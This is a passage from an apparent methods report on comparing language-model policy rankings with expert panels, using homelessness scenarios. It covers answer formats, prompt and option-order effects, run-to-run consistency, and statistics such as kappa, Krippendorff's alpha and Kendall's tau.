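Guerdan and colleagues also prove that forced answers do not contain enough information to work out which options a judge found acceptable, unless the question offers a separate answer for every combination of acceptable options. A yes-or-no question does this if it includes a "maybe" for people who think both answers are reasonable. Four policies have 15 possible combinations, which is too many to list, so it is much easier to let experts tick every policy they find acceptable.

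Full rankings keep some of the information that a single choice loses, which helps in interpreting the homelessness results. If two experts accepted the same two of the four options in every scenario, but each ordered the acceptable pair and the unacceptable pair at random, they would share a first choice 50% of the time, as the experts in Barcelona and Johannesburg did. Their average tau would be 0.67, because they would always agree on the four pairs that set an acceptable option against an unacceptable one. Barcelona's average tau was 0.23, so ties between equally good or equally bad options cannot explain most of the disagreement there. Johannesburg's 0.50 is much closer to what such ties alone would produce.

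Rankings don't show how strongly experts feel about each plan. An expert who thinks all four plans are good and one who thinks three are disastrous can rank them in the same order. Ratings show this difference, but they also depend on how generous each expert is. Asking experts to tick the acceptable plans has the same problem, and if everyone ticks the same two, the result doesn't help a charity that can fund only one of them.

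The best format for most policy benchmarks is probably a full ranking with a line drawn under the last acceptable option. It takes the expert a few seconds longer than a ranking alone, and it records their first choice, the order of the options and which ones they find acceptable.

Some researchers avoid fixed options. Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, took ten papers on Chinese social security, removed their policy recommendations and had two models write new ones. Experts then described in their own words how these compared with the originals. This method can expose weaknesses that a fixed list of options would miss, and here it showed that the models were weak at controlling fiscal risks. But free comments do not give a rate of agreement, and the demands on experts' time limited the study to ten cases.

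### How often professionals agree

In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, the ten dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time about which of two answers was better, and the ten psychologists agreed 72% of the time. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, these figures come to only about 0.50 and 0.44. On the same scale, the homelessness experts' agreement on their first choices was 0.33 in Barcelona and Johannesburg, and just below zero in South Bend. These conversions are rough because they assume that every option is equally popular.

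Jha found less agreement among the screened experts, who could also call a tie. When two of them judged the same pair of AI answers, their verdicts differed 50.1% of the time.

Agreement among the experts who estimated policy costs for Barnett and colleagues was 0.481 on a similar chance-corrected scale. In the same project, six or seven members of the public read each of 234 short stories about harm from AI and rated how severe, widespread and plausible the harm was. Their reliability score averaged only 0.07 and ranged from 0.03 to 0.19. Age, gender and race do not seem to explain the low score, since a later sample of 109 people showed no significant differences between such groups.

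The experts and the public answered very different questions, so the results don't show that experts agree while the public doesn't. The experts used a cost scale that defined each level, for example as "manageable within existing budgets", while the public had to decide for themselves what "extremely severe" meant. The experts were also all members of one research team. A fair comparison would ask both groups the same question.

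Broad questions can also produce more agreement than detailed ones. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students read 156 scenarios in which an AI agent is about to do something for a user, and independently decided whether it should act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.437 on the four responses and 0.543 on the simpler question of whether the agent should act at all. Experts on homelessness may likewise agree that a city needs permanent homes but disagree about which scheme should provide them.

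The choice of judge matters even when judges disagree only moderately. When Pochampally changed which of the three students served as the reference, one model's measured agreement with people changed by up to 25.3 percentage points, although the order of the ten models stayed fairly stable.

The largest body of evidence on homelessness comes from the questionnaires that many services use to decide who gets scarce housing. These score people's needs rather than policies, but they show how consistent professional judgements are in this field. NLIHC's *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (2025) summarises a study of four such questionnaires in Utah. Scores were more consistent when the same service provider repeated an assessment than when a different one did. The longer questionnaires, which require more training, were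 more reliable than the short screening versions. Rehn (2026), in *Chronically Inaccurate?*, analysed 57,767 records from the same state system and found that reliability fell notably after six months.

An earlier study in the US Midwest found even less stability. According to Homeless Hub's *New Research on the Reliability and Validity of the VI-SPDAT* (2018), 89% of people who took one of the short questionnaires twice received a different score the second time. A one-point difference can change what kind of housing someone is offered.

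None of this shows how much the assessors disagree, because people's lives and answers can change between interviews. It is better to have two professionals assess the same person independently. Colorado HCPF's *Colorado Assessment Reliability Analyses Report* (2020) describes a pilot that did this for 107 people. Tjam, Bowman and colleagues did the same with 44 deafblind adults in Ontario, and nearly half of the items reached a chance-corrected agreement of at least 0.60. Written policy scenarios make this kind of test much easier, since the text is the same for every reader and at every reading.

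### Mistakes, facts and values

Two experts may rank options differently because one has made a mistake, because they know different facts, or because they want different things. In the Barcelona scenario, one might overlook that the rent vouchers are temporary. Another might know that the owner of the disputed plots will not sell. A third might have all the facts right and still care more about keeping a neighbourhood together than about housing people quickly.

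Repeating scenarios can reveal careless mistakes, because an expert who misreads a paragraph once will probably read it correctly the next time, but it does not reveal a mistaken belief the expert holds both times. Measures of disagreement also cannot reveal an error that everyone shares. For example, Rehn found that the Utah questionnaires gave lower vulnerability scores to people of colour, men, older adults and veterans, even though these groups often faced greater risks.

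Researchers can find out whether experts are relying on different facts by letting them answer that they need more information. In *DelegationBench*, most of the students chose that response in only eight scenarios, and Pochampally had deliberately removed a fact from each of them. Researchers can then give the missing fact to the whole panel and ask for new rankings. If the new rankings are closer together, the experts had disagreed partly because they had different information.

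Another method is to write two versions of a scenario that differ in one detail. When Pochampally changed only whether the user had asked for an action, the share of votes for going ahead fell from 80.6% to 52.8%. In the Barcelona scenario, one version could allow the European grant to pay for land and the other could forbid it. An expert who gives the same ranking in both versions is not relying on that fact.

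Once experts have the same facts and give the same answers twice, their remaining disagreements should reflect differences in values. Written reasons help to identify these differences. Szymanski and colleagues asked experts to explain each choice briefly. One dietitian rejected an answer because its statement about carbohydrates was untrue, which other dietitians could check. One psychologist praised an answer for being short and another praised one for being thorough, a disagreement that facts can't resolve. Explanations are imperfect evidence because people often find good reasons for a choice after making it. Evidence that an expert favours the same aim across many scenarios is more convincing, and the capability tags in the homelessness benchmark could provide it.

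Le Coz and colleagues suggest that experts agreed so little on the universal scenarios because local context matters in setting priorities, and each expert would have pictured their own city. They also accept that the experts may have different policy philosophies, and their design cannot separate these explanations. The South Bend result counts against local context as the only explanation, because those two experts ranked scenarios about the same city and still rarely agreed. A direct test would set each universal scenario in a named city, describe that city to all six experts and ask them to rank the options again.

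### What to publish about the panel

Benchmark papers often leave out details a reader needs to judge a human comparison. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports, drawn from a widely used collection of tests for models that handle images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for participants. Time matters just as much in policy benchmarks, because an expert with an hour to look up land prices may rank the Barcelona options differently from one with five minutes.

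Published checklists cover most of what a policy benchmark should report. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how language researchers use human judges, offers its 20 core criteria as a minimum template. It treats recruitment, instructions and agreement between judges as crucial, and argues that authors can report them briefly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, but its rules on human baselines apply equally well to policy. It requires developers to report how people performed and any differences between the human and model versions of the test.

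When there is no human baseline, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to explain why and to give another way to interpret the score, such as results from earlier models. They must also justify that substitute. This rule would be useful for the Macau scenarios, where readers might otherwise take agreement among models as evidence that the models understand the city.

Jha recommends keeping each judge's individual answers, because averages make it impossible to study disagreement later. For a policy benchmark, this means publishing each expert's ranking, the order in which they saw the options, which options they considered acceptable, their written reasons and the date. With only two experts per city, colleagues could easily work out who wrote what, and a charity director may not want a funder to know that they ranked the funder's favourite programme last. Researchers should agree with the experts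 on what they will publish before anyone starts ranking.

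## Getting answers from the model under the same conditions

In a fair comparison, researchers give the model the same text, options, role and answer format as the experts. If the instructions differ, a model and an expert with the same views can rank four policies differently.

### Matching the task

Le Coz and colleagues tested six models, all now well behind the best: Granite 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Mini, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1. The models read the same scenarios as the experts, but their standard prompt, unlike the experts' instructions, did not mention ethics. It also told them to "act as an expert policymaker", although each scenario asks what a non-profit should do. A model could therefore recommend what a city government should do while an expert recommended what a charity should do.

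The experts and models also answered in different forms. The experts only ranked the four options, while the models chose a single option in response to one prompt and ranked all four in response to another. A model's recorded choice may therefore differ from the option it ranked first. Asking both experts and models only for a ranking avoids this.

The two GPT models also got a longer prompt than the other four, with four steps: summarise the dilemma, identify the capabilities that each policy restores, weigh the pros and cons, and rank the policies with a justification. Any difference between GPT-4.1 and Llama might therefore come from the prompt, particularly the second step, which specifies what to look for in a policy.

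Conditions are harder to match when experts bring their own background to a scenario. An expert from Johannesburg may picture that city when reading a universal scenario, but nothing in the prompt suggests it to the model. Le Coz and colleagues compared the top choices of the four non-GPT models with those of the primary Johannesburg expert on ten local and ten universal scenarios. Agreement was higher on the local scenarios, and it rose further when the prompt named Johannesburg and asked the model to take the location into account, even on scenarios that already described the city.

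This suggests that the models had not made full use of the local details, but the evidence is weak. With ten scenarios, one changed answer moves a model's score by 10 percentage points, and the test involved one expert in one city. Researchers who give the model such an instruction should also give it to the experts.

The assigned role can affect answers even more. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models what a country should do in 151 scenarios that have no correct answer. In the scenarios about a crisis or war, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different military doctrines.

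Jensen and colleagues also tested whether their fixed options left out answers that the models would otherwise give. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation and 39% of other answers. Most of the alternatives the models gave combined the listed options or added conditions to them. If the model is allowed to answer this way, the experts should be too.

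### Wording and option order

Changes in wording that would hardly affect an expert can alter a model's answer. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, had GPT-4.1 judge whether later papers had answered 90 research questions. Running the same prompt again gave a chance-corrected agreement of 0.91 to 0.95 with the first set of verdicts. Rewriting the prompt without changing its meaning lowered agreement to 0.68. Replacing the names of the possible verdicts with neutral codes, while keeping their definitions, lowered it to 0.57.

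Prompt wording can also affect how closely a model appears to match people. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 Americans had answered two questions about vaccines, using six facts about each person. Putting the person's political party first and laying out the facts as a formal survey record raised chance-corrected agreement on one question by 0.07 to 0.18. Across all the prompt changes they tested, agreement rose in 23 of 24 comparisons, but only seven gains were still significant after correction for multiple tests. In eight of the 23, the average squared error also rose. The agreement measure can improve when predictions are more spread out, even if they are no more accurate.

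A team that tries many prompts and keeps the one that best matches the panel will report too high a score. It is better to choose the prompt using scenarios that won't count towards the result, and then publish scores for several wordings.

The order of the options also needs care because it can change a model's answer. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, swapping the positions of two policy proposals changed 12 to 31% of the models' choices. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) examined models that answer without reasoning first. The order mostly affected which of its few highest-ranked options a model chose, and it had more effect when the model was less certain. Answers to dilemmas with several defensible options are therefore especially sensitive to order.

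Some newer models are less sensitive to the order of the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested how often sixteen models changed their verdict on two answers when the answers were swapped. The median rate was 9% on one benchmark and 17% on a harder one. The rate for Llama 3.3 70B, which Le Coz and colleagues also used, rose from 8% to 25%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on the harder benchmark.

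According to *GYROval* (2026), neither telling a model that the options are in random order nor asking it to reason step by step removes the position bias. Researchers have to vary the order themselves and record which policy the model chose, regardless of its position. With four options, four orders are enough to put each option in each position once.

Jensen and colleagues reshuffled the options for every run. In their five-option scenarios, each model chose each position between 17 and 23% of the time, close to the 20% expected, but in one set of two-option scenarios, Llama 4 Maverick chose the second option 65% of the time. Shuffling stops such a position bias from favouring a particular policy, but the bias still adds noise because some answers depend on position rather than content. Le Coz and colleagues do not report shuffling the options in the homelessness scenarios, so a shared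 position bias could have affected their results.

### Repeated runs in St. Louis

A model can give different answers even when the prompt and the order stay the same. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely word, but Mao found that 3 to 7% of verdicts still changed between runs. A low temperature can hide how close a decision was, because a model that gives beds only a slightly higher probability than rent help may choose beds almost every time. Researchers should test at the temperature people would use in practice, and report it.

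Pokharel and colleagues measured run-to-run consistency on two tasks in *Street-Level AI*, their 2025 study of homelessness services in St. Louis. In the first, eight models read descriptions of ten pairs of households and chose which household in each pair should get transitional housing, a longer and more intensive programme, and which should get an emergency shelter bed. An earlier experiment had given the same pairs to 458 online workers.

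Each model judged every pair of households ten times in each of four conditions. In three of them, it saw a table of facts about the households, estimates of their risk of becoming homeless again, or both. In the fourth, it saw the table and had to predict the risk before choosing.

When given only the table, each model chose fairly consistently within a given pair across the ten runs. But it favoured the needier household in some pairs and the one with better prospects in others, much as lay people had. When given only the risk estimates, each model almost always followed one principle, and all except GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the household at lower risk. Predicting the risk first had shifted about a third of the people towards lower-risk households, but it made little difference to the models.

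The second task was to rank real households by vulnerability, using their answers to a questionnaire. The households were 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. For confidentiality, the researchers used only two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. In each run, the model compared a random 40% of the possible pairs, which for families was about 97,000 pairs. The Rank Centrality algorithm then combined the results into one ranking, giving more credit for wins against households that had won often.

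Two runs of the same model produced very different rankings, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.25 for Llama and 0.03 to 0.48 for DeepSeek. The rankings also seemed to depend on different facts. Among families, moving from couch to couch had the strongest influence on Llama's first ranking, while living in a car had the strongest on its second.

The models' rankings barely tracked the official vulnerability scores and were also poor at predicting whom caseworkers placed in intensive housing programmes. Given one household that got a place and one that didn't, the models ranked the first one higher 51 to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a random ranking. The figure for the official questionnaire was 69% for single adults, but only 53% for families and 51% for young people. No ranking could predict placements perfectly, because placements also depend on which homes are available.

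Some of the instability may come from comparing different pairs in each run, because on average 60% of the pairs in one run were missing from the other. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, their 2026 follow-up, Pokharel and colleagues simulated this effect with 30 items and a fixed set of comparison results. Kendall's tau between two runs rose from about 0.55 when each run used 20% of the pairs to 1 when it used them all. If a model's comparisons are sound but its rankings vary for this reason, it needs more comparisons. Missing pairs probably don't fully explain the St. Louis result, though, because even in the smallest group each household was in about 130 comparisons per run.

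### How consistent current models are

The follow-up also used small models, so evidence on current models comes from studies in other subjects. Huang and Lee ran their standard prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.2. The chance-corrected agreement between runs was 0.97 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was only 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other.

Jensen and colleagues found much less consistency on nuclear policy, though they used a temperature of 1 and reordered the options for each run. Models gave the same answer in all five runs for 43% of the prompts about escalation, with individual models ranging from 25% (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 72% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The figure was 65% for arms control, 63% for stopping another country's nuclear programme, and 99% for whether a country should seek nuclear weapons itself, because the models almost always advised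 against it. In 24% of the escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others.

Requiring five identical answers is a strict test, because a model that gives its most common answer 85% of the time will give it five times in a row only 44% of the time. If every escalation prompt were like this, at least four of the five runs would agree on 84% of them. The actual figure was 67%, so the inconsistency must be concentrated in certain models or prompts, where the choice is closer to a coin toss. An average would hide this, so benchmark results should include each model's consistency on each scenario.

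### Turning several runs into one answer

Researchers can run a model several times on a scenario that an expert usually answers only once. Suppose the model puts rent help first in six runs out of ten and beds first in four, and the expert chose beds. If researchers use the model's most common answer, the model scores 0. If they average the scores from all ten runs, it scores 0.4. They can also compare the full distribution, 60% rent help and 40% beds, with the spread of answers in the panel, but that requires a panel of more than two or three people.

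Scoring a model on its most common answer over many runs gives it an advantage over a single expert who answers once. In the earlier example, two experts had the same true favourite and each named it 80% of the time, so they agreed on about 65% of scenarios. A model with the same favourite and error rate would also match an expert about 65% of the time if it answered once. But its most common answer over many runs is almost always the favourite, so it matches an expert about 80% of the time. The model's measured agreement with experts is then about 15 percentage points higher than their agreement with each other, although its judgement is no better.

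Averaging the experts' ratings can also raise a model's agreement score. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support messages, and their agreement with each other on the hardest quality to judge was 0.40. Two AI models' agreement with the experts' average was 0.63 and 0.65. The paper warns against concluding that the models did better than the experts, because averaging removes some of each expert's individual variation.

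Scoring each run separately and averaging the scores avoids giving the model an advantage over experts who answered only once, because extra runs then make the estimate more precise without improving the answers. If a charity would run the model ten times and use the most common answer, that answer's score is worth publishing too, but the fair comparison is with experts who also answered several times.

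The choice between single and combined runs matters less when researchers compare one prompt with another. Huang and Lee tested whether each prompt change brought the overall spread of predicted answers closer to the real one. Each of the 24 effects kept the same direction whether they used the most common answer, single runs or all the runs together. Both prompts in each comparison had the same number of runs, whereas comparing a pooled model with a single expert sets many runs against one person's answer.

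Researchers also need a rule for runs that produce no usable answer. For the ten household pairs, Pokharel and colleagues repeated the question until they got a clear choice, even from GPT-4, which had at first refused on the grounds that it was unqualified. Jensen and colleagues instead recorded refusals and failures as part of the model's behaviour. Their approach is more useful to a charity, which would want to know if the model often declines to answer.

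### When models agree with one another

Le Coz and colleagues also compared the six models with one another on all 160 city scenarios. Most pairs of models made the same top choice about 70 to 80% of the time, but the smallest model, Granite 3.1 8B, matched the others less often. Tau between the models' full rankings ranged from 0.31 to 0.65. The models' written justifications were also similar, scoring 0.71 to 0.84 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

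Le Coz and colleagues conclude that models agree most in their justifications, less in their first choices and least in their rankings. That order is uncertain because the three measures use different scales. A match rate of 70 to 80% becomes about 0.60 to 0.73 when corrected for chance, which overlaps with the range for tau. Two justifications may also look alike just because they discuss the same scenario.

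The models made the same first choice far more often than the experts, who did so in 20 to 50% of the scenarios they ranked. This agreement does not show that the models are reliable, because they are trained on much of the same text and can share the same mistakes.

In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in mathematics lessons and agreed more with one another than with the human reference. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.76 to 0.78 among the models and 0.52 to 0.60 between the models and the reference. A majority vote of the three scored 0.57 against the reference, slightly below the best single model, so pooling them did not remove the errors they shared. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), one model's average agreement on pairs of replies was 0.39 with other models and 0.11 with experts.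 The gap was smaller when the models scored each reply separately.

Mao found a case where agreement between models was even more misleading, because it made the task look much better defined than it was. Two sets of human readers agreed at only 0.17 on what had become of the 90 research questions, which suggests that the categories were unclear. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with each other at 0.60, but each agreed with the professional readers at only 0.21. Two older models agreed with each other at 0.71, perhaps because both almost never used one of the four possible verdicts.

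Close agreement between models doesn't prove that they are wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models and experts assessed cancer research, and the models agreed with one another more than the experts did. Yet the models' long answers were as close to individual experts' answers as the experts' answers were to one another. Nobody can tell whether the models' shared choices for Macau are sound until people who know the city rank the same scenarios.

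## Measuring how far two rankings agree

Once the experts and the model have ranked the same options, researchers can use several measures to quantify how similar two rankings are. Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same judges. These invented rankings of the four Barcelona options show how each measure works.

| Judge | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
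| Housing researcher | Flats | Containers | Vouchers | Land trust |
| Shelter manager | Containers | Flats | Vouchers | Land trust |
| Model | Flats | Land trust | Vouchers | Containers |

The researcher and the manager rank the plans almost identically but would recommend different ones. The researcher and the model would recommend the same plan but rank the other three in opposite orders.

### Top choices and chance

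Top-choice agreement is the easiest measure to calculate and explain:

top-choice agreement = scenarios with the same first choice ÷ all scenarios

In this single scenario, the measure is 0 for the researcher and the manager and 1 for the researcher and the model. Over many scenarios, it becomes a percentage. The rate that unrelated judges would reach is the share of scenarios in which one judge picks an option multiplied by the share in which the other picks it, added up over all the options. If both judges pick each of four options equally often, the rate is 4 × (0.25 × 0.25), or 25%.

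The usual way to correct for chance is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

With an expected rate of 25%, observed rates of 20%, 33%, 50% and 55% become about −0.07, 0.11, 0.33 and 0.40. The homelessness experts matched one another at the first three observed rates, and GPT-4.1 matched the two Johannesburg experts 55% of the time on average.

When there are fewer options, more of the agreement between two rankings could be due to chance, so the same percentage agreement gives a lower kappa. In *Reliability without Validity*, GPT-4o picked the correct one of two answers 66.7% of the time on a benchmark called JudgeBench, which gave a kappa of 0.31. With four equally popular options, 66.7% would give a kappa of 0.56. *Reliability without Validity* recommends reporting both raw agreement and kappa, with kappa as the main result. The gaps between the two were much larger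 on another benchmark, MT-Bench, but there the raw rate leaves out ties and kappa includes them, so chance explains only part of the difference.

### When one option is popular

The 25% rate assumes that judges have no favourite kind of policy. Suppose instead that every scenario has one option offering permanent housing, and that two judges each pick it 70% of the time and pick the other three options 10% of the time each. If they chose independently, they would match 52% of the time (0.49 + 0.03). An observed rate of 55% would then give a kappa of 0.06, compared with 0.40 if all four options were equally popular.

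When two judges favour different options, they agree less often by chance, so the same observed agreement gives a higher kappa. If one judge picks permanent housing 70% of the time and the other picks shelter beds 70% of the time, the agreement expected by chance falls to 16%. If they match in a third of scenarios, kappa is 0.21, compared with 0.11 for two judges with no favourites.

Whether this correction is fair depends on why the judges favour an option. If experts often choose permanent housing because they know it works, kappa removes some of the agreement that comes from their shared expertise, along with the agreement that comes from luck. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes this objection and a related one, that the formula calculates chance agreement as if judges always guessed, which people don't do.

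In an example from *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators sorted 57 medical trials by whether they had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on 84% of the trials, yet kappa was 0.04. One evaluator had put every trial under "individual", and when an evaluator gives every item the same label, their kappa with any other evaluator is zero, however often the two agree.

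Zec and colleagues suggest always using a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.88 for the same trials. It has the same form as kappa but another expected rate:

expected rate in AC1 = sum of share × (1 − share) over all options ÷ (number of options − 1)

Each share is the average of the judges' shares. With four equally popular options, AC1's expected rate is again 25%, but it falls as one option becomes more popular, whereas kappa's rises. For the two judges who both favour permanent housing, AC1's expected rate is 16%, so a match rate of 55% gives an AC1 of 0.46.

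That makes AC1 a poor choice for testing a model. A model that always picked permanent housing would match one of these judges in 70% of scenarios, with an AC1 of 0.67 and a kappa of 0. A charity would want to know that the model had ignored the details of each scenario, so kappa is the better measure here.

Kappa's expected rate of chance agreement also requires categories that mean the same thing in every scenario, but in a policy benchmark option 1 may be container homes in one scenario and a job scheme in the next. If researchers base the rate on how often a judge picks each option number, they measure only whether the judge tends to pick the first or last position. They need to label each option by type, such as emergency shelter or permanent housing, or else assume a rate of 25% and say so. Publishing the score of a simple rule, such as "always choose permanent housing", also helps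 because readers can compare it with the model's score.

### More than two judges

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

The observed disagreement is the average disagreement between judges on the same item, and the expected disagreement is the average between answers drawn at random from the whole set. Alpha uses every item with at least two answers, so it works with several judges and with missing answers. It would suit the homelessness benchmark, where six experts ranked the universal scenarios but only two ranked each set of local ones.

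Anyone calculating alpha also chooses how much each disagreement counts, so the measure can take account of the order of the answers. The researcher and the manager differ by one rank on flats and one on containers, and agree on the other two options. If each gap is squared, their average disagreement is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4, or 0.5. The average for unrelated rankings of four options is 2.5, so alpha is 1 − (0.5 ÷ 2.5), or 0.80. The researcher and the model differ by two ranks on containers and two on the land trust, which gives an average of 2 and an alpha of 0.20.

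If every difference in rank counts the same, both pairs disagree on half the options. Unrelated rankings would disagree on three-quarters, so alpha is 0.33 in both cases, and the large difference between the manager's ranking and the model's disappears. (These figures use the expected disagreement for a large benchmark; a correction for small samples changes them slightly.)

What counts as a good alpha depends on the task. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports alpha for people's answers in 20 datasets. It was 0.90 for how lonely the writer of a text seemed, 0.72 for the star rating implied by a restaurant review, 0.38 for moral judgements and 0.01 for which synthetic voice sounded more natural. The paper treats about 0.2 as the lowest level at which the answers clearly have something in common. An alpha of 0.4 would therefore be poor for restaurant reviews and normal for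 moral judgements, which are probably closer to policy dilemmas.

Ratings need a measure of agreement such as alpha because correlation does not show whether one judge is harsher than another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the example of a model that follows people's scores closely but always marks 0.3 points lower. Its scores could have a correlation of 0.95 with theirs but a kappa of only 0.45. If a charity funds every plan rated 4 or above, the 0.3-point difference could decide which plans get money.

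### Kendall's tau

Written as a formula, Kendall's tau is:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

The researcher and the manager disagree only on the order of flats and containers, so their tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. The tau would be the same if any other two neighbouring options were swapped instead. The researcher and the model agree on the three pairs that include flats and disagree on the other three, so their tau is 0.

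Four options form six pairs, so tau can take only seven values. If two rankings are unrelated, the chance of each value is the share of the 24 possible rankings that produce it.

| Pairs in the same order | Tau | Chance if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 21% |
| 3 | 0 | 25% |
| 2 | −0.33 | 21% |
| 1 | −0.67 | 13% |
| 0 | −1 | 4% |

Two people ranking at random would reach a tau of 0.67 or more in one scenario out of six, so a high tau in a single scenario is weak evidence of agreement. Under random ranking, the standard deviation of tau, a measure of how far results typically fall from their average, is about 0.49 for one scenario and 0.155 for the mean of ten. The Barcelona experts' mean tau of 0.23 is about one and a half standard deviations above zero, which chance could easily produce, while the Johannesburg experts' 0.50 is more than three standard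 deviations above zero.

If judges can tie options, researchers should use the version of tau called tau-b. Suppose two experts give the same ranking, with flats and containers joint first, then vouchers, then the land trust. Ordinary tau is only 0.83 because the tied pair still counts in the total number of pairs. Tau-b adjusts for the ties and gives 1.

Readers also need to check which scale a paper uses. Le Coz and colleagues call their measure a "normalized Kendall tau distance", but it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, whereas a distance is usually 0 for identical rankings. On the scale they describe, the Johannesburg experts' 0.50 means that they agreed on three-quarters of the pairs. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, it would mean that they agreed on only half, no better than chance. *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (2012) uses another scale, on which tau is the share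 of pairs in the same order, so unrelated rankings average 0.5.

### When the measures disagree

Top-choice agreement and tau gave opposite results in Johannesburg. GPT-4.1 made the same first choice as an expert in 55% of comparisons, slightly more often than the two experts matched each other (50%). But its average tau with the experts was 0.28, well below the 0.50 between the two experts.

When two judges share a first choice, they agree on at least three of the six pairs. If their rankings were otherwise unrelated, their tau would average 0.50 in scenarios where they shared a first choice and −0.17 in the rest. Sharing a first choice in 50% of scenarios would then produce an overall tau of 0.17, and sharing one in 55% would produce 0.20. GPT-4.1's tau of 0.28 is not far above 0.20, so it agrees with the experts mostly about the first choice. The experts' tau of 0.50 is three times what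 their shared first choices alone would produce, so they largely agreed about the weaker options too.

Tau gives a swap between third and fourth place as much weight as one between first and second. Whether this matters depends on the decision. It matters in the Barcelona scenario because the charity must recommend one plan, and nobody will fund the plan it ranks third. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) criticizes tau for the same reason in a technical setting where only the top items will be used.

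Top-choice agreement solves this problem bluntly, since a judge who puts the expert's favourite second gets no more credit than one who puts it last. Average overlap, which *Finding Influential Bloggers* (2015) sets out, gives partial credit:

average overlap = average, over every depth d, of (options in both judges' top d) ÷ d

For the researcher and the manager, the overlap is 0 at depth one and 1 at depths two to four, an average of 0.75. For the researcher and the model, the overlap at depths one to four is 1, 0.50, 0.67 and 1, an average of 0.79. These averages are high partly because any two rankings of the same four options overlap completely at depth four. Unrelated rankings average 0.63, and reversed rankings average 0.42.

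Another method is to weight the pairs in tau. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) weights each pair by 1 divided by the sum of the two options' ranks, so a swap between first and second place (1/3) counts more than twice as much as one between third and fourth (1/7).

| Measure | Researcher and manager | Researcher and model | Average if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same first choice | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
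| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted tau | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average overlap | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Alpha on squared rank gaps | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

The two top-weighted measures give different answers about which pair is closer, so "top-weighted" is not a precise enough description for a paper's methods section. Average overlap is probably the better choice for a single grant, because a shared first choice raises the score at every depth but the last. It is also useful when the runner-up would get the money if the first plan fell through, for example because the city withdrew the land. If the charity can fund two plans and their order doesn't matter, the overlap at depth two is enough, and by that measure the researcher and the manager agree completely.

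Rank-biased overlap, a popular alternative, works poorly for short lists. It adds up the overlap at each depth, using weights that shrink with depth and sum to 1 only for an infinitely long list. With the setting in *Personalized RewardBench*, which puts 20% of the weight on the first depth, two identical rankings of four options would score 0.59 unless researchers rescale the result.

### Comparing written reasons

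Rankings don't show why a judge chose a plan. The researcher might prefer flats because tenants get a normal lease, while the model prefers them because no construction is needed. They would then disagree if the city offered flats on short leases. Comparing written justifications could reveal this difference in reasons. Le Coz and colleagues tried this with the six models, but they had no written reasons from the experts to compare.

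They used Sentence-BERT, a program that converts a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The justifications scored 0.71 to 0.84, even though the models' rankings often differed. Le Coz and colleagues suggest that models justify choices in similar ways but weigh the options differently. That is possible, but the scores could be this high even if the reasons were different.

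A dispute about AI creativity shows why. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that different models' answers to the same open-ended prompts had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, and concluded that models converge on the same ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) then measured the similarity of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was still 0.70 to 0.72, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. Most of the increase from 0.11 to about 0.7 therefore comes from answering the same question.

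Jiang and colleagues were partly right, since their pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Both teams used a different embedding program from Le Coz and colleagues, so 0.7 is not an exact floor for the homelessness scores. Sharing a scenario should still raise those scores in the same way.

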